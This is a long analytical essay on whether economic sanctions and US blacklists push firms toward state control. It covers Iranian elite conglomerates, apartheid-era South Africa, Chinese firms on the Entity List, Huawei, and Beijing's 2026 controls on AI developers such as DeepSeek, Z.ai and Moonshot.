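In Iran, some sanctioned businesses belonged to the people who made the policy the sanctions were meant to change. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces with a political mission, owns companies in many industries. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, controlled the conglomerate Setad during the nuclear negotiations of 2012 to 2015, when he also made the final decisions on the nuclear programme. In *On Target?*, Draca, Garred and colleagues (2022) asked whether sanctions had hurt these owners.

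Draca and colleagues looked at the lifting of sanctions rather than their imposition. If sanctions were costing a company money, good news about a nuclear deal should raise its share price. They identified 50 companies on the Tehran stock exchange in which the Revolutionary Guards or Setad held stakes, and compared them with 88 with no known connection to either. They left out companies that supplied the nuclear programme, since those companies would have lost business under a deal.

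The best test came in November 2013, when negotiators in Geneva began their final round on a Wednesday afternoon, a few hours after the exchange had closed for the Iranian weekend. Encouraging reports came out before the exchange reopened on Saturday, and the parties announced an interim agreement before trading began on Sunday. Over those two trading days, shares of unconnected companies rose about 0.65 percentage points a day more than usual, and shares of companies linked to the Guards and Setad rose a further 1.26 points a day. Draca and colleagues estimate that the Guards and Setad gained about $465 million over the two days.

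To check that this was not luck, the same calculation was repeated for all 388 two-day windows between April 2012 and July 2015, and Geneva had the largest gap. News coverage of the negotiations over the whole period gave a similar pattern. When Donald Trump, who opposed the deal, won the American election in 2016, the elite-linked companies fell more than the others.

The sanctions were therefore costing both the elite and unconnected companies money. But share prices reflect what investors expected, and they cover only listed companies. Setad's property alone, which was not on the exchange, was worth an estimated $52 billion in 2008. Draca and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the prospect of these gains influenced the negotiators.

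Many people claim that sanctions helped the Guards build their business empire, and the Geneva result does not rule this out. A conglomerate could lose value under sanctions and still grow relative to weaker private rivals, or buy them cheaply. Draca and colleagues cite a 2006 *Wall Street Journal* report that American pressure on Iranian banks was hurting companies without political connections and giving hardliners the chance to buy them. Phenomenal World (2023) argues that Iran's richest households did far better under sanctions than its poorest and took a larger share of the country's wealth.

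Neither account measures how big the Guards' businesses would have become without sanctions. The Guards had been in business long before the nuclear sanctions, starting with arms production and services for their own veterans, and their political influence would have helped them expand anyway. Sanctions plausibly helped these businesses grow, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence on Russian firms. This would be a different route to state control, because when the Guards buy a private company, the security establishment appoints its managers and doesn't need to offer the company anything in return for obedience.

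### When business turned on its government

Business leaders can also turn against their own government, as supporters of sanctions hope. Late-apartheid South Africa is the usual example. From July 1985, Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans to South African borrowers, and by September the government had suspended repayment of much of the country's foreign debt. That month Gavin Relly, who chaired the country's largest company, Anglo American, led a group of businessmen and newspaper editors to Zambia to meet the African National Congress, the banned liberation movement. President P. W. Botha objected to the trip.

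The timing fits, but other things had changed besides the loan crisis. An uprising in the black townships had begun a year earlier, and the government had declared a state of emergency in July. The uprising had helped frighten the banks, and it gave businessmen reason to fear for their companies even if every foreign bank had renewed its loans. Anglo American was also unusual because Harry Oppenheimer, Relly's predecessor, had been giving money to the liberal opposition for decades. The meeting in Zambia cannot show whether companies with large foreign debts broke with the government sooner than companies without them, which is the evidence one would want before crediting the banks.

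Outside pressure also had the opposite effect in South Africa, where it brought some private firms a new customer. After the United Nations imposed a mandatory arms embargo in 1977, Armscor, the state arms company, gave private South African manufacturers much of the work of replacing foreign weapons. In 1985 the government could offer business much less, because it was itself short of foreign currency.

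The contrast fits the idea that firms stay loyal while the state can compensate them for their losses, though two episodes from one country are weak evidence. Anglo American is a poor guide to how AI developers would behave. It had mines and a long history of opposition politics, and it faced a government that was visibly losing its grip on power. A Chinese developer short of chips faces a government with plenty of money and firm control.

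### Who gives the orders?

Economists have measured these firms' revenue, assets, staff, borrowing, state contracts and share prices, but not who made their decisions. Ahn and Ludema use state ownership, as does Nigmatulina, but only to sort firms into groups at the start. They do not examine whether sanctions led the state to take over more firms or appoint more directors. State contracts come closest to measuring state power, but they show only the state's leverage over a firm.

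In one case Nigmatulina mentions, the Russian government went further. It nationalised Promsvyazbank, a large private bank, and then gave it the job of serving defence companies that sanctions had hurt. Officials decided what the bank was for and whom it would lend to. Her regressions would count the resulting loans as higher borrowing by the defence companies, but would not measure the change in who ran the bank.

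A fall in sales to the state can just as easily be mistaken for a loosening of ties. The firms that lost their imports after 2022 sold less to the state. If such a firm then needed officials' help to get smuggled components, those officials could have told it what to build and for whom, but its accounts would show only the fall in sales.

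## What did American trade blacklists do to Chinese firms?

The Entity List targets particular firms, as the 2014 sanctions on Russia did, and cuts them off from goods and technology, as the 2022 sanctions did. Before 2018, Washington never added more than 25 Chinese firms to the list in a year. Since then it has added about 140 a year, and 308 in 2024 alone, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026).

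### Aid to blacklisted firms and their competitors

*Sanction Busting or Industry Boosting*, by the political scientist Jialu Li, offers two explanations for how Beijing responds to the blacklists. If officials want to protect politically connected firms, help should go to those firms. If they want to win a technological competition, help should also go to other firms in the same industry, including ones that Washington has not blacklisted.

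Li began with 270 Chinese firms that Washington had put on the Entity List by April 2022, then identified 4,655 competitors that had bid for the same contracts, held the same specialised certificates, faced them in lawsuits or sold very similar products. Because Washington blacklisted firms in different years, Li used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Li counted a blacklisted firm and its competitors as affected from the year of the listing, and compared them with firms that no listing had yet affected.

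Blacklisted Chinese firms won about 14.2 more government contracts within two years. The patent office handled their applications about 20% faster and approved more of them. Each firm received about $14.4 million more in subsidies over three years, mainly through industrial-policy programmes, although that figure seems to cover only publicly traded companies. Subsidies rose for state-owned and private firms but not for joint ventures.

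Officials who want China to make its own sensors or routers have good reason to support several manufacturers, since some will fail and Washington may blacklist others. This would account for the aid to competitors, which is hard to explain as political favouritism because an official who owes a favour to a blacklisted firm's owner has no reason to give contracts to its competitors.

However, the contract figure, an average of 14.2, mostly reflects the blacklisted firms' competitors, which outnumber them 17 to 1 and were never on the list themselves. Li shows that the increase remains when the blacklisted firms are left out, but gives no separate estimate for them. The figure is also a count of contracts, so it doesn't measure their value. And every firm in the data is affected eventually, so if Beijing was already promoting the industries that Washington later targeted, its existing plans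 could look like a response to the blacklist.

The figures come from conference slides and are provisional. For a 2025 dissertation, *Navigating Weaponized Trade*, Li assembled data on 845,000 subsidies, up from about 39,700, and 2.3 million government purchases. The conclusion is the same, but the slides present subsidies as an extra benefit for blacklisted firms, while the dissertation shows them also going to comparable firms in the same industries. This strengthens the case that the subsidies reflect industrial strategy.

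Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used a different method and also found an increase in state money. They matched each blacklisted company on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges with one that was not blacklisted but had similar productivity, equipment per worker, ownership and past subsidies. Subsidies to the blacklisted companies rose by about 23% relative to their matches, but only in the first year. The increase went to companies blacklisted under a presumption of denial, while those under case-by-case review got no measurable increase and built up their inventories instead.

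Government help therefore seems to have gone where the restrictions were harshest, as one would expect if officials were compensating firms for their losses. If Beijing was also subsidising the unlisted companies, as Li's results suggest, the 23% understates its total response. Warrinnier reports a similar pattern for companies connected to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation with its own businesses and militia. These companies got cheaper loans, lower taxes and higher subsidies, and when Washington began to sanction the Corps in July 2020, their shares lost only 1 to 2% relative to others.

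Chinese state support may be less generous now. Most of these data end around 2022, when direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement in China peaked, according to the American research organisation RAND. This support has since levelled off or fallen as local budgets tightened.

### How much the firms shrank

The aid did not prevent large losses. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American research contractor, followed 149 blacklisted firms between 2012 and 2024. On average, these firms lost 58% of their revenue, 33% of their staff and 36% of their assets relative to similar firms. Their profits and solvency did not change measurably, so they seem to have survived by shrinking.

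Albertson and colleagues suggest that a ban on buying American inputs reduced sales so much because the firms' products got worse without American parts, because customers saw a blacklisted supplier as a risk, or because the firms could no longer fill their orders. They cannot tell which of these explanations is right.

The study's sample is small and favours survivors. Of 1,227 Chinese firms from the list, only 149 had enough data, including at least three years of accounts after the listing. A firm that closed within two years would not appear. The firms were also fairly small, averaging about 640 employees before they were blacklisted. Zhipu, one of the main AI developers, was added to the list in January 2025, after the data end.

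Hayakawa and Yang found much smaller losses. Assets fell by about 6% in the first year, but this result disappeared when they used another method, and income did not change significantly. They studied only publicly traded companies, which can raise money from shareholders, and followed them for about a year. Albertson and colleagues included private firms and found that losses grew over five years. These differences probably explain part of the gap between the results, but nobody has repeated either study's analysis on the other's firms.

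The combination of higher subsidies and lower sales fits neither Russian episode. Nigmatulina estimates that the 2014 targets grew, and the firms that lost imports after 2022 sold less to the state. If a Chinese firm shrinks while its sales to the state stay the same, it becomes more dependent on the state without receiving anything new. A hypothetical firm has sales of 100, including 10 to the government. If its total sales fall by 58% and government orders stay the same, the government's share rises from 10% to about 24%. None of these studies reports that share for blacklisted firms.

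### Did they invent more or less?

A firm that can replace American technology through its own research needs the state less. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that blacklisting made this harder. It compared firms blacklisted between 2013 and 2019 with firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. The blacklisted firms filed 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one.

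The fall in patent filings came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed no fewer patents, and by some measures more. The firms with the most valuable patent collections suffered less. After blacklisting, firms worked less with Americans and more with inventors in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Part of what the firms lost was therefore access to people, which a subsidy does not easily replace.

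Several other studies found the opposite. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, concluded that blacklisting stimulates innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (2025) reports more patent applications and research spending. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports more innovation at blacklisted firms and at their Chinese competitors and suppliers, where state-owned enterprises led the improvement. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that research spending relative to firm size rose by 16.58% in the year after a listing. Subsidies caused part of the increase, which was larger in state-owned firms. Hayakawa and Yang, however, found no significant change in research spending.

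| Study | Firms and years | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms that patent regularly, blacklisted 2013–2019 | 9.9% fewer patents |
| Anwar and colleagues | Blacklisted firms, 1997–2021 | More innovation |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers, 2013–2022 | Research intensity up 16.58% |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List* | Publicly traded firms, 2017–2022 | More patents and research spending |
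| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and IT firms, 2015–2022 | No significant change in research spending |

Hayakawa and Yang suspect that the higher research intensity in earlier studies is an artefact, because research rises as a share of assets when a firm's assets shrink and its research budget stays the same. This seems to explain only part of the increase, since the 6% fall in assets they found would raise the ratio by about 6.4%, well short of the 16.58% rise. Hu and colleagues also found an increase in research spending itself, though Hayakawa and Yang object that this estimate does not correct for how Washington chooses its targets.

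The studies also cover different firms and periods. Most of those that report gains use companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, while Cao and colleagues include any firm that patents regularly. The blacklisted firms in their sample were added to the list by 2019, before many of the chip and AI companies. A firm can raise its research budget within months, but the resulting patents may take years.

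Estimates of the damage also depend on the comparison firms. Cao and colleagues found that patenting also fell slightly at non-blacklisted Chinese firms in the same technical fields. If that is right, comparing blacklisted firms with them understates the damage. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports instead that non-blacklisted competitors innovated more, in which case the comparison overstates the damage.

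Patents are also a less reliable measure of invention when the government may be favouring the applicants. If the patent office approves more applications, and faster, as Li found, firms have a reason to file more without inventing more. Cao and colleagues' quality measure is less affected because they base it on filings at American, European and international offices. Of these results, theirs is the most persuasive for firms that had American research partners. For other firms, it is unclear whether blacklisting led to more invention.

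### Huawei

Huawei is the best-documented blacklisted firm, though it is far from typical. The United States added it and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the list in 2019. Google could no longer provide services for Huawei's new phones, and Huawei developed its own operating system. After the United States extended the ban to foreign-made chips in 2020, Huawei also lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that had made its best processors.

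One of the first large transactions to follow was Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. The buyers were a group of phone dealers and a company owned by the Shenzhen city government. Honor could not get parts reliably while it belonged to Huawei. The sale raised cash for Huawei, but it also let Honor escape the blacklist, so it was only partly a rescue by the state.

Huawei increased its research spending from 101.5 billion renminbi in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang. Its 2022 accounts show government grants of about 6.6 billion renminbi, equal to roughly 4% of that year's research spending, so Huawei paid for most of its research in other ways. The grant figure excludes cheap loans, equipment orders from China's state-owned telecoms operators and public money invested in Huawei's suppliers.

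Huawei's dependence on the state probably increased most through its suppliers. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, whose main shareholders include state funds. That month, according to Bloomberg, the American semiconductor trade group warned that Huawei was building a network of chip factories, some under other companies' names, with about $30 billion in state support. If that is right, Huawei replaced a private Taiwanese manufacturer with factories that the Chinese state partly owns or finances.

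Beijing also depends on Huawei, which makes the Ascend processors, and cannot easily let the company fail. A British Academy collection lists "the strengthening of sanctioned firms" among the unintended risks of security measures. Huawei may be an example, and a stronger national champion can bargain with officials as well as obey them.

Huawei has looked for influence abroad as well as relying on Beijing, and Li's dissertation uses it as a case study of how sanctioned firms do this. Using data on 41,256 partnerships between companies, Li found that sanctioned foreign firms formed new supply-chain partnerships with American firms, which then lobbied more on issues that mattered to their partners.

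People have disputed who directs Huawei since long before 2019. The company says its employees own it. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 1%, and a trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of employees. In 2019 the academics Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued that employees have only a contractual right to share in profits. They concluded that Huawei may in effect belong to the state if the committee works like an ordinary union, because Chinese unions answer to higher union bodies under party leadership. Huawei replied that employees elect the representatives who choose its board, and that the union does not run the business.

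Even if Balding and Clarke are right, the blacklist did not create this structure. Showing that it increased state control would require evidence that officials took over decisions from Huawei's managers after 2019, such as which chips to develop or which customers to supply first. Huawei's role in national chip plans makes that plausible, but a company that had lost its foreign suppliers would also choose that role for itself.

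### From support to control

There is fairly good evidence that blacklisting increased state support, but the evidence that it increased state control is mostly indirect. No published study seems to have measured whether party committees gained power, or state funds bought more shares, at blacklisted firms compared with similar firms. Li counts government contracts without separating military orders from the rest, and none of the other studies measures military contracts.

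The closest work is by another political scientist, Junda Li, who describes six weeks of interviews with officials and technology firms in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Wuhan and Hefei in the *2024 IRIS Graduate Student Summer Fieldwork Report*. He hypothesized that sanctions push private firms to seek the government's protection, and he writes that the interviews largely confirmed his expectations about how firms react. But these cities have unusually active industrial policies, and interviews there cannot show what firms would have done without sanctions. In early 2026 he still listed a paper on sanctions and the semiconductor industry as work in progress.

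*Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) measured the Chinese Communist Party's formal role inside companies, but not how sanctions affected it. In 2015 the party told state-owned enterprises to write its role into their corporate charters. By 2018 nearly 6% of publicly traded private companies had added such clauses, although the policy did not apply to them. These companies mostly chose symbolic wording over clauses that gave the party a say in decisions or appointments. Adoption was most common at companies with politically connected directors or chief executives, according to SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a Stanford summary of the study.

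Most American blacklisting came after companies adopted these clauses, so it cannot explain them. If a blacklisted company added a party clause today, that would be weak evidence that blacklisting had tightened state control, because private companies have added such clauses without being blacklisted, and often as a gesture. A new party cell would be even weaker evidence, since party rules already call for one wherever three or more members work.

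Blacklisting could increase state control by driving away investors who restrain the party, even if Beijing gives the firm nothing. Lin and Milhaupt found that state-owned enterprises with large private shareholders, or with shares traded in Hong Kong or abroad, adopted less intrusive clauses, and they think these investors held the party back. Nobody seems to have tested whether blacklisting has this effect, and private companies may behave differently from state-owned ones.

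Experts also disagree about how much control there was left to gain. *The Chinese Government's Evolving Control of the Nonstate Sector* (2021), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to serve it, whoever owns the shares. If so, blacklisting can change how often Beijing uses that power but hardly adds to it. *Fused Together* (2024), by CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US military, notes that direct evidence of Beijing intervening in a private firm's specific decisions is rare, because the system relies on indirect influence. Both could be right, but if outsiders rarely see Beijing use its power to compel firms, they have little evidence that a blacklist increased it.

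### Which firms does Washington choose?

The firms Washington blacklists tend to have had more state support beforehand. Hayakawa and Yang found that companies with larger subsidies and higher productivity were more likely to be blacklisted, while state ownership made no significant difference. Jialu Li also found that the previous year's subsidy predicted blacklisting, along with research spending, the share of staff in research, profits and the firm's age.

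Looking at a firm only after it was blacklisted can make earlier state support and military ties seem like effects of the listing. The battery maker CATL is an example, though the list in its case was the Pentagon's 1260H list. CNA reports that CATL received more than $390 million in subsidies in the first half of 2023, the most of any company on China's domestic exchanges. It also had a joint venture with a subsidiary of a state-owned group that makes missiles. Both the subsidies and the joint venture came before the Pentagon listed CATL in January 2025.

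Difference-in-differences can account for an existing gap between firms, but it can't as easily account for a firm that was about to move closer to the state anyway. Suppose a firm agrees to develop military radar, and the Chinese government will raise the firm's subsidies from 10 to 15 in return. The US blacklists the firm because of that agreement. Subsidies to a similar firm without the radar work stay at 10. The estimated effect of the blacklist would be 5, even though the blacklist did not cause the increase.

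Researchers can reduce this problem but not remove it. Hayakawa and Yang match firms on past subsidies and check that they were on similar paths before the listing. Those steps would miss the radar agreement, because American officials may know about it from intelligence before it shows up in the firm's accounts. Jialu Li compares affected firms with firms that a later listing would affect, so every firm in the comparison either interested American officials at some point or competed with one that did. But officials still had some reason to act against one firm in 2019 and another in 2021, and it could be a new tie to the armed forces.

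This bias would make blacklisting appear to push firms towards the state more than it does. The bias is probably worse when measuring state control than when measuring subsidies, because American officials choose firms partly for their security ties. A better test would use firms that lost American technology because of someone else's conduct, such as a subsidiary blacklisted along with its parent. If state funds then bought stakes in those subsidiaries, or Chinese officials began to choose their projects, the firms' own earlier ties would be a less likely explanation.

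## Are Chinese AI developers coming under closer control from Beijing?

During 2026 Beijing took over several decisions that Chinese AI developers used to make themselves. Officials now have a say in whether a leading researcher can travel abroad, whether a founder can sell to a foreign buyer and how a new model leaves the country. Nearly all of these powers concern cross-border activity. There is much less evidence that officials choose what the developers research.

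The developers grew as private firms, with varying amounts of state money. DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng, which paid for its early work. Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, began in 2023 and raised money from venture funds and Alibaba. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2019 and already had state-backed funds among its shareholders when Washington blacklisted it.

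Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment, register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and keep the answers within the party's political limits. Officials could therefore keep a model from Chinese users even before the newer measures, which mostly govern what goes abroad.

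### Researchers and their families

China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned firms for years. The travel approval requirement that became public in May 2026 is unusual because it covers people at private companies. According to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, officials choose people by how much their work matters to the country, not only by seniority or employer. Founders, researchers and executives have all been told they are on the list.

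In 2025 the authorities only advised top AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. Some engineers had to report their trips, but didn't always need permission. Employers now help enforce the stricter system. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that researchers have been asked to hand their passports to their companies, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

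Since September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives have also needed approval, even for a short trip, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Bloomberg report. This isn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the family of everyone on the list. The purpose is presumably to keep children at home so that researchers who travel have a strong reason to come back.

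New regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September and gave officials a separate legal ground for stopping citizens from leaving the country. They apply to people who have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Each AI technique Beijing adds to its export list could bring more researchers under this provision.

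The government has not publicly explained the travel list, but Bloomberg's sources said a key aim was to prevent technology leaks. They did not say how many people it affects or how often officials refuse a trip, so it is hard to judge how much it restricts travel in practice. If nearly everyone who applies gets permission, the list is mainly a nuisance and a warning. It could also backfire, since engineers who want an international career may decide to leave before they become important enough to list.

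### Selling the company or moving it abroad

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and built it largely on other companies' models. Although the company had moved from China to Singapore, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks blocked its sale to Meta in April 2026 and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a guide to Chinese policy on agents. The authorities also barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China while they investigated, the *Financial Times* reported.

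The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Chinese officials have since begun investigating whether several other AI start-ups that moved abroad broke export-control law. In early June the government also issued broad new rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.

Beijing also planned to require official approval before companies such as Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance could accept American capital, according to an April Bloomberg report cited in *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions*. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have banned some American investments in Chinese AI and required reports on others. A Chinese developer that needs a lot of capital now has to rely more on the Hong Kong stock market, third countries or Chinese investors,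 some of which are state funds, even if neither government orders those funds to invest.

The Manus case is the clearest example of Beijing overruling a company, because officials undid a completed sale. But Manus was selling itself to an American developer, so the case is weaker evidence about companies such as DeepSeek that have shown no wish to leave China.

### Downloading a model and using it online

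In June and early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including some not yet released. Officials discussed restricting both closed and open models. One of Reuters' sources said the officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, and setting new limits on who may fund AI start-ups.

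Two of the sources said the authorities were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and feared that Washington might use it against China. Beijing also had reasons to worry about its own developers' models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours tighter chip controls, describes a conflict between China's policy of spreading open models around the world and its concern about what the most capable ones can do.

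On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The proposal was milder than the summer meetings had suggested, because it would not restrict online use.

Foreigners can use DeepSeek's model through its website or download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The website runs the model on DeepSeek's servers, and officials can order the company to close it. But they can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and anyone who has a copy can alter the model and keep using it whatever DeepSeek or Beijing later decides.

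Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* gives the ministry's explanation of most of the cases below. The last row comes from *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a party-owned newspaper.

| How the technology reaches a foreigner | Treatment under the October proposal |
|---|---|
| A website, an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers | Outside the controls |
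| A small model that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| A model or method that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Export of open-source AI technology | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| A Chinese company runs its model in its own cloud abroad | Simplified treatment |
| A model with restricted technology installed locally abroad | May be restricted |
| Core technology of models trained on nationally sensitive data, or of agents for defence and core government work | Banned |

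Officials have the most influence just before a developer first releases a model, because anything already public is exempt. Until the rules are final, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, including licences for foreign use and changes in who owns or controls the technology. This requirement took effect the day the ministries published the draft, and it also covers transfers already under way. A company planning a sale like Manus's could have to register it.

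DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations by 22 October, six days after the proposal. MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Because registration was this quick and can cover future models, it looks more like giving notice than undergoing an inspection. The ministry could gain real power over releases just by slowing registration down or asking for more information.

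Some developers may prefer the new system. The founder of a start-up that sells abroad told 财联社, a Chinese financial news service, that companies previously had to guess what was allowed and had limited their foreign business to be safe. A securities analyst said the same uncertainty had made foreign customers hesitate. Both were talking to the Chinese press about a new government policy, so their enthusiasm may be exaggerated. But the complaint about guessing is plausible, and it means a formal rule can give a cautious company more freedom than an unwritten one.

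The ministry said the revision was routine and aimed at no particular country, and that it wanted to stop people from using AI to write malicious software and attack critical systems, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Cui Fan, an economist interviewed by Global Times, was more direct about the rivalry, complaining that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology. He said the list would stop foreigners from picking out China's most advanced work.

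### Which chips may they buy?

Beijing increasingly decides which advanced American chips Chinese developers may buy, even when Washington allows the sale. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. Bloomberg reported the next month that officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese chips.

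Most of these were private instructions to companies, and when officials gave a reason, they cited security. The import licences that allowed ByteDance and Tencent to bring in some H200s in August 2026 are more formal, and they let officials favour one developer over another.

Government guidance on which chips to use can affect research more than a travel permit requirement does, because engineers have to write and test their software for a particular processor. According to the *Financial Times*, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's after the success of its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend processors, but ran into repeated technical failures and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. It kept the Ascend chips for running the finished model, which is easier.

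If this account is right, officials influenced how DeepSeek did its research and delayed one of its products. But DeepSeek could stop following their advice once the drawbacks became too great, and the newspaper reported no penalty. DeepSeek would have had less freedom to do this if officials had given an order, or if it had no Nvidia chips to go back to.

### The inquiry into the use of Claude

In September 2026 the CAC began examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Claude, Anthropic's model. The regulator had called in the heads of several leading developers but focused on these two, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary that relies on Gizmodo for this part. These details were relayed through several sources, so they need more caution than the reports on travel.

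The inquiry followed an accusation from Anthropic. In a report on misuse of its models, the company said the material sent to Claude included users' conversations with its competitors' models. It counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some contained names, email addresses and confidential business information.

One likely reason for sending such requests is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. American companies object to distillation because it lets a competitor copy their progress cheaply. The CAC was reportedly worried that Chinese companies had exposed confidential data to a foreign model. Anthropic and the regulator both want the practice to stop.

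This is the most direct case of an American company's action leading to supervision by Beijing, but it fits poorly with the idea that the state is taking its developers under its protection. The CAC was investigating a possible breach of users' privacy, which a regulator might do no matter who reported it. The inquiry also threatened a method that had helped DeepSeek and Moonshot keep up with American competitors.

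### Military use

In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior State Department official who said that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the armed forces and connected defence organisations. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that a White House memo claimed Alibaba was helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claims nonsense. Z.ai has rejected the American claim that its research aids China's armed forces.

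The procurement records are stronger evidence that the military wants to use DeepSeek's models than that the company works for the military. Anyone, including an army or an arms manufacturer, can download the models without the company's help or knowledge. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, an open model from Meta. Meta said that its terms forbade such use, and the use did not bring the company under Beijing's control.

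A contract under which DeepSeek's own engineers adapted a model for a military customer would be more persuasive evidence, as would an order to keep a model secret for that customer. The October proposal would ban exports of the core technology of agents used for national defence, so officials evidently expect China to have such agents. However, the published accounts name no developer that makes them.

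### Z.ai after the Entity List

The US Commerce Department blacklisted Z.ai in January 2025, saying its AI research had advanced China's military modernisation. The company said the decision had no basis in fact. Comparing Z.ai before and after the blacklisting gives a rough test of whether American pressure pushes a developer towards the state.

Before the listing, Z.ai's investors included Alibaba, Tencent, state-backed funds from Beijing and a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Within about two months of the listing, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had invested another 1.8 billion renminbi in total (about $250 million). The timing fits the replacement argument, in which the state fills a gap created by foreign pressure.

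DeepSeek's release of R1 that January, the same month as the listing, makes this hard to interpret, because local governments all over China suddenly wanted an AI company of their own after it came out. State money was also reaching developers that the United States had not blacklisted. StepFun, for example, took an investment from a Shanghai state company in December 2024. OpenAI, a competitor, put the total state-backed investment in Zhipu at more than $1.4 billion by June 2025, but that figure doesn't separate investment before the listing from investment after it.

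In January 2026, Z.ai raised about HK$4.35 billion (roughly $560 million) by selling shares in Hong Kong, more than twice what the three cities had invested the previous March. The Entity List does not stop a company from raising money, so Z.ai could still find private capital. A firm on the Treasury's SDN list would have struggled to do so.

Z.ai did become more dependent on Chinese hardware. In the month of its share sale, it released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. One would expect this of a company that cannot legally buy American chips, though other Chinese developers were also moving toward Chinese hardware.

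None of the new controls singles out Z.ai. Alibaba and ByteDance attended the same Commerce Ministry meetings, the CAC's inquiry concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the travel reports name DeepSeek and Alibaba. If blacklisting had brought Z.ai under tighter control than its competitors, the difference should appear in these measures. Z.ai's experience suggests that state investors were quick to help after the blacklisting, but it gives little reason to think that the blacklisting changed who makes the company's decisions.

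Pressure from American companies may now matter more to Z.ai than the Entity List. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says the model is late partly because American developers have become better at blocking distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says DeepSeek's researchers have estimated that losing distillation altogether could put them nine months behind the best American models, up from three to six. A Chinese ministry can offer a developer money or computing power to compensate, but it can't supply a better model's answers.

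### Moonshot and the rule on overseas data centres

Moonshot is a useful second test because it relied heavily on computing power outside China. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused it of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand. He also said it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, its newest release, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

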